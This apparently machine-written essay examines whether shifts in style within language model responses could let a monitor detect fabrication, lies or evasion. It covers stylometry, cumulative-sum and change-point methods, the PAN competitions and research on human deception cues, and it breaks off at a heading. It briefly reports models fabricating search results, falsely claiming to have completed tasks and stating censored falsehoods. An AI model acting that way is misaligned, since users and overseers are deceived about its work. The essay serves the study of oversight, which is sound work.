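# Shifts in Style as a Signal of Dishonesty in Language Model Responses

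## What a stylistic break is and why it might reveal dishonesty

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude write fluently, but some of what they write is false. Readers often can't check the facts, so they look for indirect signs of falsehood. One possible sign is a change in style partway through a response, when the text starts to hedge, turns formal or falls back on stock phrases. A monitor, a system that reads a model's responses and flags some for review, could in principle look for such changes.

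Take an invented case. A user asks a chatbot how the old mill in her town burned down and what the official inquiry found. The response reads:

> The mill burned down in 1911, and people still argue about it. Half the town thinks the owner did it for the insurance. With regard to the subsequent inquiry, it would appear that the relevant authorities conducted a comprehensive review and that appropriate findings may have followed in due course.

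The opening is short and chatty. The last sentence is longer than the other two combined, contains no finding, and would fit almost any inquiry.

The mill response changes style, which is how a text says something, as distinct from what it claims. Style includes word choice, sentence form, punctuation and tone. Tone is the attitude that the wording conveys, which is friendly at the start of the mill response and official at the end. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, also counts the ordering of arguments and a writer's characteristic boilerplate as style. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as casual chat, legal prose or an official statement. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, note that linguists use "style" for the habits of a person or group, and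 that formality, which computer scientists usually treat as style, is closer to register. A monitor has reason to use the wider sense of "style", which includes register, because the change of register is most of what a reader notices in the mill response. The response also contains two hedges (words or phrases that weaken a claim), "it would appear that" and "may".

Stylometry, the statistical measurement of style, developed mainly as a way to identify who wrote a text. It typically compares how often common words occur, especially grammatical words such as "of" and "that". Yang and Carpuat cite an argument that authors differ because they write in subtly different registers. If so, a stylometric tool will respond to a change of register as readily as to a change of author.

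A stylistic break is a measurable change of style between one part of a response and the next. It differs from a high level of some feature. Suppose two 200-word responses each contain eight hedges. One spreads them evenly, while the other has none in the first hundred words and eight in the second. Both average four hedges per hundred words, but only the uneven one contains a break. To judge a level, a monitor needs an outside comparison, such as how much the model normally hedges on this kind of question. To judge a break, it can compare later text with the response's own opening, so a model that is always cautious does not trigger it. However, this method misses a response that is false throughout and written in one even style. Breaks are also hard to measure in short passages. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard set of 67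 grammatical and lexical features to compare registers, and those features become stable only in texts of about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the 27-word sentence about the inquiry.

### Error, fabrication, lie and evasion

Several quite different things could lie behind that sentence, and an operator would want to do something different about each.

The model may simply be wrong. Perhaps a local history in its training data describes an inquiry that never took place, and the model repeats it. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, call this inaccuracy rather than dishonesty, because the claim matches what the model represents as true. The remedy is to check the claim against an outside source and correct it. The style of the response is unlikely to reveal the error. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception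 Detector for AIs*, would not expect a detector to flag a model that gives wrong answers about an event because of its knowledge cutoff.

Or the model has no information about an inquiry and invents one, because fires usually lead to inquiries. Fabrication is invented content presented as fact, whether or not the model represents it as false. Much of what people call "hallucination" is fabrication, and *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) criticizes how often writers conflate hallucination with lying. Fabrication and lying are hard to separate in practice. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) mentions an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 that fabricated a report of search results which it knew the user could not verify, and OpenAI's o3, which claimed to have completed tasks it had not done. At least the first case also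 looks like a lie. When a monitor detects fabrication, an operator would want it to hold back the passage until someone has checked it, or to demand a source. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists systems that cite references among the ways to reduce invented output.

A lie is a statement that contradicts what the model represents as true. The stricter traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and to intend the listener to believe it is true. The statement itself need not be false. In a story by Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in a cemetery, believing he is elsewhere. The prisoner has still lied, but a fact-checker would miss it because the comrade happens to be there.

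To apply any of this to a model, researchers need a way to establish what the model believes. Ren and colleagues take its belief to be the answer it gives consistently when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise, and they count a statement made under pressure as a lie when it contradicts that answer. Their definition also includes the intention to mislead, but they build this into the situations they write rather than testing for it in each case. The method has gaps. *The Singapore Consensus* calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, add that a model playing a company's press officer may hold different beliefs while in that role, in which case the contradiction is not a lie. Where a lie does seem likely, operators would want to investigate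 the model as well as correct the sentence, because a system that misreports one thing it knows may misreport others. Smith and colleagues picture a deception detector raising alerts about likely deception both in safety tests and after release.

Finally, the model may have the inquiry's findings and avoid giving them. Evasion is a response that avoids the question or withholds known information without openly refusing. It is not lying on the traditional definition, because a lie requires a statement, and a person can mislead using only true statements. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex this week. She answers that her ex has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she had a date with him the night before. A lie detector scores only assertions, as Hopkins and colleagues point out, so it can miss a good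 deal of concealment. A monitor for evasion would therefore need to compare the response with the question, and the natural follow-up is to ask a narrower question.

Research on political interviews has a more developed vocabulary for this. *PolERo* (2026), a study of evasion in Romanian politics, adopts a scheme that divides answers into clear replies, ambivalent replies and clear non-replies. "I won't discuss that" and "I don't know" are clear non-replies, and neither is evasion, since the speaker is open about not answering. Ambivalent replies include answers too general for the question, half-answers and dodges. *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which uses the same scheme, describes a further type in which the answer starts on the topic and then shifts to a different point from the one asked about. A stylistic break is likely in this type of answer because it changes direction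 partway through.

*CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) uses a language model to sort answers, with instructions that describe an ambivalent reply as "indirect, vague, partial, or hedged". If hedging helps decide which answers are labelled evasive, a monitor that counts hedges will score well against those labels however hedging and evasion are really related.

### The hypothesis as a chain

The case for a monitor based on stylistic breaks needs four things to be true:

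1. The model's internal state differs when it fabricates, lies or evades.
2. That difference reaches the wording.
3. The change in wording is large enough to measure.
4. Few harmless causes produce the same change.

The monitor fails if any one of them fails. A model could register a falsehood internally but write it in the same style as everything else. Or its style could change at every falsehood but also at every change of subject, which would make the flags useless.

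Deceptive models may not share a distinctive internal state. Smith and colleagues compare the problem with interrogation, which works on people (to the extent that it does) because liars are more likely to be under stress. A model may have no counterpart to stress. They imagine a model that is just an enormous table of stored answers. Some of the answers might be deceptive by outside standards, but no pattern in the table would distinguish them from the rest. Real models are not tables, but Smith and colleagues expect the simpler kinds of deception to use separate mechanisms with little in common. An example of simple deception would be a dog that has learned to whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, without any thought of what its owner will believe. Research on models' internals is also divided. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) cites several groups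 that extract a signal correlated with truth or honesty from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes to produce each word, and another group that concludes models encode several distinct notions of truthfulness.

Fabrication may not cause a stylistic break. Hopkins and colleagues describe a model that picks a multiple-choice answer because it is marked with a star, then justifies the choice from the content of the question and never mentions the star. If the process that writes the justification has no access to the real cause of the choice, the model has no hidden knowledge that could disturb its prose. They suggest this lack of access as a possible explanation but did not test it on the model's internals.

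There are still decent reasons to expect a signal. The most obvious is that a model's uncertainty may show in its wording. A model with little information about the mill inquiry has many possible continuations and little reason to prefer any one, and vague phrases fit nearly all of them. Developers also encourage models to express doubt. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from mistakes.

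Training a model on particular subjects may give it a distinct register for them. Casademunt and colleagues study models that Chinese developers trained to censor politically sensitive topics. These models often refuse, deflect or state falsehoods when a user raises such a topic. When asked how policies in Xinjiang have affected Uyghur traditions, Alibaba's 2025 model Qwen3-32B opens like an official statement, saying that "The Chinese government has always been committed to protecting and promoting" them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) describes a subtler form of censorship in answers to political requests in Chinese, where models send the user to official channels or heavily qualify the reply without refusing. Answers like these would stand out against a casual conversation, but many sound official from the first word and so contain no break in style. A break should appear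 only when the sensitive subject comes up partway through a response about something else.

However, stylometry can find where the author of a document changes because two people have different writing habits, whereas a single model writes the whole response. The model also chooses each word based on the preceding ones, so a casual opening tends to lead to a casual continuation, and its developers have trained it to write smoothly. A model asked for code that uses a nonexistent programming library can write it as tidily as it would for a real one.

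A stylistic break can have many harmless causes. A response may move from an anecdote to a point of law, quote a document, or add a medical warning that the developer requires. A user may ask what experts think and then what the model itself concludes, and a good answer ought to change register between the two. Honest doubt can also cause a break, and this case is harder to handle. A model that writes plainly about a fire and then hedges about the inquiry into it, because it has little information about the inquiry, is doing what a careful person would do, and a monitor that flags the change would mistake honesty for dishonesty. Hedging could therefore be a fair sign that a claim is shaky but a poor sign that the model is dishonest.

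### How to score a monitor

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 responses, of which 100 are dishonest, and flags 60 of the dishonest ones and 90 of the honest ones. Its true positive rate, the share of dishonest responses that it flags, is 60%. Its false positive rate, the share of honest responses that it flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The base rate, the share of all responses that are dishonest, is 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. Precision, the share of flagged responses that are dishonest, is 60 out of 150, or 40%, so most flagged responses are honest.

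A weakness at any step from the internal state to the measurement lowers the true positive rate, and the losses compound. If the internal state differs in 80% of dishonest responses, the difference affects the wording in 80% of those, and the measurement detects 80% of the responses with altered wording, then the signal identifies only about half of the dishonest responses (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Harmless causes of stylistic breaks raise the false positive rate.

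All of these figures depend on already knowing which responses are dishonest. Smith and colleagues regard this labeling as the main obstacle in the field, because labeling a response deceptive means making a claim about what the model believes and is trying to achieve. If the labels are wrong, a monitor can score well by detecting something else, such as role-play.

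## How a change of style is located within a text

A program can locate a change of style by splitting a text into pieces, measuring the style of each, and marking a break where the difference between pieces exceeds a threshold. Researchers developed this method mainly to find where one author takes over from another, for example in a partly plagiarized essay. A dishonesty monitor would instead use it to find changes of style within a language model's response that might signal dishonesty.

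### Splitting and measuring

The pieces can be sentences, paragraphs or windows, which are runs of several consecutive sentences. Short pieces locate a break more precisely but contain fewer words to measure. In the invented response about the burned mill, the three sentences have 12, 11 and 27 words. The first two contain no hedges and the last contains two, a rate of 7.4 per hundred words. Deleting the single word "may" would roughly halve this apparently large jump.

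Stylometry traditionally counts grammatical words, also called function words, which are useful because writers need them whatever the subject. Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti (2026), in *STEB*, a benchmark for measures of style, count 390 of them and 69 phrases such as "instead of". A program can also record sentence length, the mix of nouns and verbs, or short sequences of letters or words, called n-grams. Some systems concentrate on punctuation. Księżniak, Węcel and Sawiński (2025), in *OpenFact at PAN 2025*, trained neural networks to recognize particular punctuation habits before training them to find changes of author.

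Most recent systems rely on learned style embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from texts. Developers typically train the network to give similar lists to texts by the same author and dissimilar lists to texts by different authors, so a program can compare two passages by comparing their lists. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested 40 models and feature sets on 96 datasets. On the English tasks, the best learned embedding scored 50.8 out of 100 overall, against 41.5 for n-grams and 36.5 for function words, but no measure came first on every kind of task. Embeddings are also harder to interpret. A reviewer can confirm that a passage has twice the usual number of hedges, but can't easily say what a shift in hundreds of unlabeled numbers means.

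### Comparing the pieces

A 27-word sentence is long for a chat and ordinary in a contract, so the program has to express each measurement relative to some norm. The usual way is a standardized score:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the measurement for one piece, and the standard deviation describes how far pieces typically are from the mean. If a chatbot's sentences average 15 words with a standard deviation of 6, the 27-word sentence has a z of (27 − 15) / 6 = 2.

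How well a change of style can be located depends on the norm used for comparison. Comparing each piece with the whole document works well when a short insertion interrupts a long text by one main author, but badly when the style changes halfway through, because the mean then falls between the two styles and neither half is far from it. Comparing each sentence with the next avoids that problem, but a single odd sentence then produces two apparent breaks, one on each side. A monitor could also use the opening of the response as the norm, provided it is long enough to give a stable average.

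A cumulative-sum rule, which comes from industrial quality control, adds up the evidence from successive sentences:

S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + z_i − k), starting from S_0 = 0

The program raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold, h. At every sentence, it subtracts a constant, k, to allow for ordinary variation. S can't fall below zero, so a long opening with no change in style can't push it far down and delay a later alarm.

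The numbers in the following table are invented for illustration. In this example, five sentences have hedge-rate scores of 0.2, −0.4, 1.9, 2.3 and 2.1 relative to a chatbot's ordinary replies, and the operator sets k to 0.5 and h to 4.

| Sentence | z | Previous S + z − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0 + 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4 | 1.4 |
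| 4 | 2.3 | 1.4 + 2.3 − 0.5 = 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 3.2 + 2.1 − 0.5 = 4.8 | 4.8 (alarm) |

The alarm comes at the fifth sentence, although the change began at the third. An operator can find the starting point by going back to the last sentence where S was zero. With S at zero, a single odd sentence would need a z above 4.5 to set off the alarm. The mill response has only one official sentence, at the end, so this rule would miss it when applied to sentence length.

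Lowering h would catch shorter breaks but cause more false alarms. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, a standard approximation gives roughly one false alarm per 340 sentences of unchanged style with the settings in the table. Real style scores do not fully meet these assumptions. The rule responds only to increases, so to catch a decrease, such as a sudden drop in sentence length, the program has to run a second sum with the signs reversed.

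A monitor that reads finished responses can use the text on both sides of a possible break. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Segmenting Human–LLM Co-authored Text via Change Point Detection* for documents that people write partly with a language model. For every possible cut, their basic method multiplies the difference between the average scores before and after the cut by √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of sentences on the two sides. The multiplier is small when one side is very short, because an average over one or two sentences is unreliable. For the five invented scores, cuts after the first, second, third and fourth sentences give 1.1, 2.4, 1.8 and 1.0. The largest value falls after the second sentence, where the change happened.

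Li and colleagues prefer this method to the simpler one of judging each sentence by its own score, which depends heavily on a cutoff that is hard to choose in advance. Their method still has some of this problem, because someone must decide how large a difference counts as a break.

A text may contain several breaks, or none. Adding cuts always makes the sections more uniform, until every sentence is its own section. In *LA-CPD*, Yang, Mao and colleagues (2026) therefore find the best set of cuts for each possible number of cuts, then apply a penalty that grows with the number. They also reward a cut according to how much several sentences on one side differ from several on the other. They consider a jump between two neighboring sentences weak evidence because scores fluctuate with content even when the same source wrote every sentence.

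### From plagiarism detection to the PAN competitions

Much of this work grew out of intrinsic plagiarism detection, the search for copied passages using only the suspect document. A teacher who can't find the source of a copied paragraph may still notice that it doesn't sound like the rest of the essay. PAN, a workshop series on stylometry and text forensics that began in 2007, runs shared tasks, competitions in which teams submit software for the same problem. Its *Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis 2026* (2026) calls style change detection "the only means to detect plagiarism" when there are no texts to compare.

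PAN explored intrinsic plagiarism detection in its early years and introduced a broader task in 2016, whose history Schmidt, Römisch and colleagues (2025) trace in *Team "better_call_claude"*. The 2016 task was to sort a document's passages by author, in the hardest version without knowing how many authors there were. Both entries used hand-chosen features of individual sentences, and both did poorly. In 2017 PAN asked only where the style changed, but this was still slightly beyond the available methods. In 2018 it asked only whether a document had one author or several. Results improved, and the organizers gradually made the task harder again, asking for changes between paragraphs in 2020 and between sentences in 2022. One team in 2022 got a nearly perfect score by looking up information online, so the result reflects the data rather than an ability to detect changes in style.

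In 2020 a system based on a pre-trained language model clearly beat the older approach of grouping passages by hand-chosen features. By 2024, according to Schmidt and colleagues, almost no entries used only traditional stylometry. Scores rose, but it became harder to tell which properties of the text produced them. Since 2023 the organizers have controlled how much the topic varies within a document, because in earlier datasets a change of author often coincided with a change of topic.

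### PAN 2025

The 2025 competition is a useful test case because it required a decision at every sentence boundary. *Overview of the Multi-Author Writing Style Analysis Task at PAN 2025* (Zangerle, Mayerl and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 documents at each of three levels of difficulty, which the organizers assembled from posts in four Reddit communities about world news, politics, history and legal advice. The easy documents cover several topics, so a change of subject is a strong clue. The medium documents vary less in topic, and each hard document covers one topic and combines sentences of similar style. The organizers gave the teams 70% of the documents for training and 15% for checking their systems, and kept the remaining 15% for the final test.

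Twelve teams took part. The best scores were 0.959 on the easy documents, 0.825 on the medium and 0.830 on the hard, each from a different team. A program that always answered "no change" would have scored between 0.439 and 0.453.

These scores are values of F1, which combines precision with the true positive rate (usually called recall in this field):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

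The monitor in the earlier example, with a true positive rate of 60% and a precision of 40%, has an F1 of 0.48. F1 is low whenever either figure is low, so a program can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the single most obvious case.

PAN uses macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "change" and "no change". A program that always answers "no change" scores zero on the first and roughly 0.9 on the second, so its average is about 0.44 to 0.45. The scores of this baseline imply that between 78% and 83% of the boundaries had no change of author, so the program is right about four times out of five.

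A system can score 0.83 and still make many mistakes. Among 1,000 boundaries from the hard documents, about 172 would be real changes. A system that found 123 of them and raised 47 false flags would score 0.83, yet it would miss 49 changes, and more than a quarter of its flags would be wrong. Other mixtures of errors give the same score, so an operator can't work out the false positive rate from F1 alone.

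An operator could instead ask a language model where the style changes. Schmidt and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 Anthropic model with no special training for the task, came close to the winning team on the medium documents but fell well behind on the hard ones. Rivera Soto and colleagues ran a small test of finding other texts by the same author. An embedding model picked the right text first 83% of the time, compared with 59% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better.

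### PAN 2026 and the problem of reply words

For 2026, PAN switched from Reddit posts to fan fiction, stories in which amateur writers reuse existing characters and settings. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overview of PAN 2026* that these stories supply longer excerpts that stay on one topic. Sung, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-author style detection with stylistic embeddings*, report unofficial results on the 2026 validation data, which teams use to check their systems. Their best system combines embeddings from two language models, DeBERTa and Mistral-7B.

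| System and data | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best team at each level, PAN 2025 test | 0.959 | 0.825 | 0.830 |
| Always "no change", PAN 2025 test | 0.439 | 0.440 | 0.453 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, PAN 2025 test | 0.856 | 0.818 | 0.661 |
| Sung and colleagues, PAN 2025 test | 0.958 | 0.858 | 0.844 |
| Sung and colleagues, PAN 2026 validation | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.769 |

Scores on the medium and hard documents fell in 2026 even though the training set had more than ten times as many sentences. The true drop may be larger, because Sung and colleagues used the same validation data to choose their thresholds and the final version of each model.

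Sung and colleagues suspect that the earlier systems had learned to spot words that open a reply. Reddit users reply to one another, so in the 2025 documents a new author often begins with "Exactly", "Yup", "Ah" or "Yeah". A system that recognizes these words can find many changes of author without measuring anyone's style. Fan fiction has no such markers. The explanation is plausible and would also account for the odd fact that the best 2025 score on the hard documents was slightly higher than the best on the medium ones. But they support it mostly with sample documents and didn't, for instance, delete the reply words and measure the scores again. The two datasets also differ in other ways, including genre and document length.

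The two writers' samples contain some real differences of style. In a discussion of the World Cup, one writes "football" and the other writes "soccer". A monitor should respond to this kind of choice, since the writers mean the same thing and express it differently.

### Short sentences and changes of topic

Sentences in the PAN 2025 data have a median length of 15 words. Schmidt and colleagues found that over 10% of them were exact duplicates and that hundreds contained only punctuation. Moderators' messages account for much of the repetition. "In general, be courteous to others" appears 3,296 times, and the five most common sentences make up about 7% of the training and validation data. A system can memorize these repeated sentences, and a one-word sentence like "Yup" has almost no style to measure.

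The usual remedy is to use more context. Schmidt and colleagues built a system that reads all of a document's sentences in order, so it can classify a very short sentence partly by its position. It worked fairly well, but they acknowledge that its strength comes more from using the order and distribution of sentences than from isolating style, and they worry that it won't carry over to other kinds of text. Sung and colleagues gave their system several sentences on each side of a boundary, which raised its score from 0.689 to 0.718 on the 2026 medium documents and from 0.764 to 0.769 on the hard ones. Li and colleagues give longer sentences more weight because the scores of short ones are noisier.

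None of these remedies can add evidence that the text lacks. Standard grammatical measures that stabilize only at about 400 tokens can't be used reliably on many chatbot replies, let alone on one suspicious sentence. A monitor can average over wider windows, but a ten-sentence window will dilute an evasion that lasts two sentences.

A change of topic can also be mistaken for a change of style. A passage about an official inquiry needs words like "authorities" and "findings" that a passage about a fire does not. A program that includes vocabulary in its measure of style will report a break between the two even if the writer's manner stays the same. In one of the 2026 fan fiction samples, the most visible clue to a change of author is that the story moves from a city park to a remote mountain village. A detector that flags this boundary because the scene changed still gets credit for finding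 the change of author.

Researchers have tried to train embeddings not to confuse topic with style. One approach pairs texts by the same author on different topics, so that the network can't use the topic to match them. Another uses artificial examples that express the same content in different styles. Rivera Soto and colleagues tested embeddings on a task that requires matching texts by style, in some versions with a decoy that shares the topic but not the style. StyleDistance, an embedding trained on artificial examples, scored 44 out of 100, while LUAR-CRUD, an embedding trained to recognize authors, scored about 20. When the task was to find other texts by the same author, LUAR-CRUD scored 78 and StyleDistance scored 50. Information about content probably helps to identify authors because they tend to return to the same subjects. But it interferes with detecting changes in style, so the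 embedding that best identifies authors may be the wrong one for a monitor.

Even a good embedding would not fully solve the problem. Rivera Soto and colleagues note that style and content may not be entirely separable, and in the mill response both change at the same sentence. To find out which change caused a high score, a researcher would need to check whether the same model's honest answers about other inquiries also shift to an official style when the inquiry comes up.

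### A change of author is not a change in honesty

The PAN scores measure how well systems detect changes of author. A chatbot's response normally has one author, the model, so under PAN's rules the correct answer at every boundary would be "no change". Any reported change would count as a false positive, whether the next sentence was true, mistaken or a lie. An F1 of 0.83 therefore does not show how often a stylistic break in a response indicates dishonesty.

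Work on documents that people write with a language model is closer in subject but has the same limitation. Yang and colleagues correctly classified 79.6% of sentences in a test set that mixed human writing with text from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, compared with 74.7% for an earlier method. Their scores depend on how predictable each word is to a language model, which helps to separate machine text from human text, but a response written entirely by a model has no human passages to find.

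A model tends to keep the style it began with, so breaks within a single response are likely to be fainter than those in the PAN competitions. PAN's organizers join text from people who made no attempt to match one another. Sung and colleagues note that current datasets lack documents whose authors worked together to make the transitions smooth. They also tested their systems on five other kinds of text. The systems scored lowest, between 0.61 and 0.69, on instructions, which have a standard format and vocabulary and are common in chatbot replies.

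The procedure can still be used, because both the cumulative sum and the before-and-after comparison work on any score that a program can attach to a sentence, including hedge rate or formality. To learn whether the breaks are related to honesty, researchers would have to replace PAN's author labels with labels for honest and dishonest sentences. They would also need honest responses on the same subjects for comparison, since a model may change register at the same point for a harmless reason.

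## Whether lying changes the way people write

Psychologists were comparing honest and dishonest texts long before language models existed. In a typical experiment, researchers ask volunteers either to describe something truthfully or to lie about it, so they know which texts are lies. They then look for cues, which are features more common in one set of texts than in the other. Knapp, Hart and Dennis used a computer to count such cues as early as 1974. If lying reliably changed how people write, that would be some reason to look for similar changes in the output of models, which learned to write from people.

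### Why a lie might show in the wording

According to one theory, lying takes more mental effort than describing what happened, because a liar has to invent an account and keep it free of contradictions. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, explain that this theory predicts that liars will write shorter, simpler sentences with a less varied vocabulary. They should also use fewer words that draw a contrast, such as "but", "except" and "without", and more words for plain actions, such as "walk" and "go". Psychologists expect the effect to be weaker in writing than in speech, presumably because a writer can stop and think.

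A second theory is that liars protect themselves from blame or discomfort by distancing themselves from their claims. If so, they should use "I" and "my" less often, use "he" and "they" more often, and hedge. In the mill response, the sentence about the inquiry fits this description well because it hedges twice and doesn't name the "relevant authorities".

In 1981, Johnson and Raye proposed reality monitoring, the theory that memories of real events contain more sights, sounds, places and times than memories of imagined ones. An invented account should therefore contain fewer of these details. Supporters of the related verifiability approach also expect liars to leave out names, places and times, but because someone could check them. On this view, liars may have plenty of detail available and still choose vague or irrelevant material.

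Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings*, point out that deceivers often lack first-hand knowledge and are also trying to persuade. These pressures can affect style in opposite ways. A person who writes a fake hotel review might avoid "I" because there was no stay to recount, or use "I" more than usual to make the stay sound real. A high or low count of "I" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which approach the writer took.

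### What the combined studies found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies of the same question. To put them on one scale, researchers usually convert each result to an effect size called d:

d = (mean in lies − mean in truths) / standard deviation

Suppose truthful texts average 5 first-person pronouns per hundred words, lies average 4.5, and the standard deviation is 2.5. The average for lies is then 0.2 standard deviations lower, so d is −0.2. By convention, researchers call a d of about 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever its sign.

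*Cues to deception* (DePaulo, Lindsay, Malone and colleagues, 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues to lying, in behavior as well as wording. Liars were less forthcoming than truth-tellers and told less compelling stories. Their stories also had fewer ordinary imperfections, which suggests that an unusually smooth passage may deserve as much attention as an awkward one. But many of the cues were only weakly linked to lying or had no discernible link. The cues were stronger when people were motivated to succeed, especially when their identity was at stake rather than money.

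Hauch and colleagues (2015), in *Are computers effective lie detectors?*, combined 44 studies that used software to count wording, covering 79 cues. Liars' texts showed more signs of mental effort, more negative emotion, more distance from events, and fewer words for sensory perceptions and for thinking. These differences matched the predictions, but the overall effect was small and varied with the type of event, the liar's motivation and several other factors.

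Contrary to the prediction, liars did not sound more uncertain than truth-tellers. *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues* (Hauch, 2015), the dissertation that contains the same analysis, reports that truth-tellers used slightly more terms of uncertainty. This counts against treating hedging as a sign of lying. A possible explanation is that honest people mention the gaps in their memory, while liars who want to be believed have little reason to do so.

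The amount of detail in an account has distinguished truth-tellers from liars better than most cues. *The relationship between complications, common knowledge details and self-handicapping strategies and veracity* (Vrij, Palena and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2016 meta-analysis in which truth-tellers gave more details than liars (d = 0.55). However, the number of details is largely a matter of content rather than style, so this result gives only limited support for monitoring style to detect dishonesty.

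Even the published figures may be too high. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, used data from the field and computer simulations to argue that publication bias, small studies and the small number of estimates behind many cues may have greatly inflated their apparent effects. Suppose, for example, that the true effect of a cue is 0.1, and many teams each test it on 40 liars and 40 truth-tellers. At that sample size, an effect has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant. Only about 7% of the teams would get a significant result, and roughly one in nine of those results would be in the wrong direction. If journals published only the significant results, every published effect would be at least four times its true size, and a meta-analysis would average these inflated figures.

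### What a small effect means for one text

A real but small average difference between lies and truths can be of little use for judging a single text, because the two groups overlap so much. If lies and truths are equally common and a cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in each, the best cutoff is halfway between the two averages. The share of texts it sorts correctly is the share of a standard bell curve that falls below d/2, where d is the difference between the averages in standard deviations.

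| Size of effect (d) | Best accuracy, equal numbers of lies and truths | Lies flagged if the cutoff also flags 10% of truths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% | 14% |
| 0.55 | 61% | 23% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 59% |

The imaginary monitor described earlier, with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, would need a cue with an effect size of about 1.5, nearly three times that of total details.

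People detect lies no better than a program that uses one small cue. Hauch cites a 2006 meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo in which judges were right 54% of the time over more than 24,000 judgments. They recognized 61% of true accounts but only 48% of lies, so they leaned toward believing what they were told. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested whether people do badly because they look for the wrong cues or because good cues are scarce. According to Hauch, they found that the cues are weak and that people do not generally rely on the wrong ones.

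A program can sort texts more accurately by combining cues. Ten unrelated cues with a d of 0.2 each would together act like a single cue with a d of 0.63 and sort about 62% of texts correctly. Real cues are correlated, though. A writer who uses "I" less often also uses fewer personal pronouns in total, so counting both adds little.

### Cues that change with the subject

Some programs have scored far above 62%. In 2011, Ott and colleagues reported 89.8% accuracy in detecting fake opinions. But a high score on one collection of texts can come from how researchers assembled it. Velutharambath and colleagues note that for some collections of reviews, researchers took the honest reviews from genuine sources and asked other people to write the fake ones. A program can then do well by learning how the two groups of writers differ, without learning anything about lying.

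Gröndahl and Asokan reviewed research on written English to see whether the same cues appeared across different kinds of text. Nine of the studies linked deception to emotional language and seven to a lack of specific detail, but five found more first-person pronouns in deceptive texts and four found fewer. Results differed even between two experiments by the same team. In the email experiment, deceivers wrote longer and simpler messages than truth-tellers. In the experiment using conversation or text chat, their messages were shorter and more complex, but those differences were not statistically significant.

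The reviewers conclude that there is no evidence of a stylistic trace of deception that stays the same when the content changes. They think researchers have mostly found vocabulary that happened to accompany deception in a particular collection of texts. They recommend comparing what different texts say instead. Their evidence is indirect, since a review can't separate the effect of subject matter from the effects of the many other differences between the studies.

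Velutharambath and colleagues ran a more direct test. They gave participants a statement, asked them to write an argument for it, and asked whether they believed the statement. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, whether or not the statement was true. This definition is close to the one used for lies by models, and it means a program cannot identify deceptive arguments just by checking facts.

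The project produced three datasets. In the first, which was in German, participants reported their beliefs only after writing. Because people can come to believe what they argue, the researchers then collected two more datasets, one in German and one in English, in which participants reported their beliefs both before and after writing.

In all three, the usual cues had negligible, statistically insignificant correlations with deception. The researchers also tried classifiers based on counted features, smaller pre-trained language models and large instruction-following ones. All performed close to chance, though some did well on older datasets. The older English datasets contained some significant cues, but the correlations were weak and the useful cues differed between datasets. The large language models tended to call nearly everything truthful, and bigger ones had the same bias. Their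 explanations often cited factual accuracy or the presence of personal opinions.

However, the participants had little at stake, and people arguing an assigned side may not feel that they are lying. The participants were also arguing about a claim rather than describing an experience, so reality monitoring would not predict much difference. Cues may therefore still exist in personal stories or when the writer is under pressure. But the results are strong evidence against a cue that works everywhere, and a chatbot's answer to a factual question is more similar to these arguments than to a witness statement.

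Cues to lying may not carry over between cultures. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which liars from individualistic cultures used fewer first-person pronouns than truth-tellers, while liars from collectivistic cultures used more. Truthful people writing in a second language can also produce simple accounts with little detail, which resemble the expected style of a lie.

### Lies inside mostly true accounts

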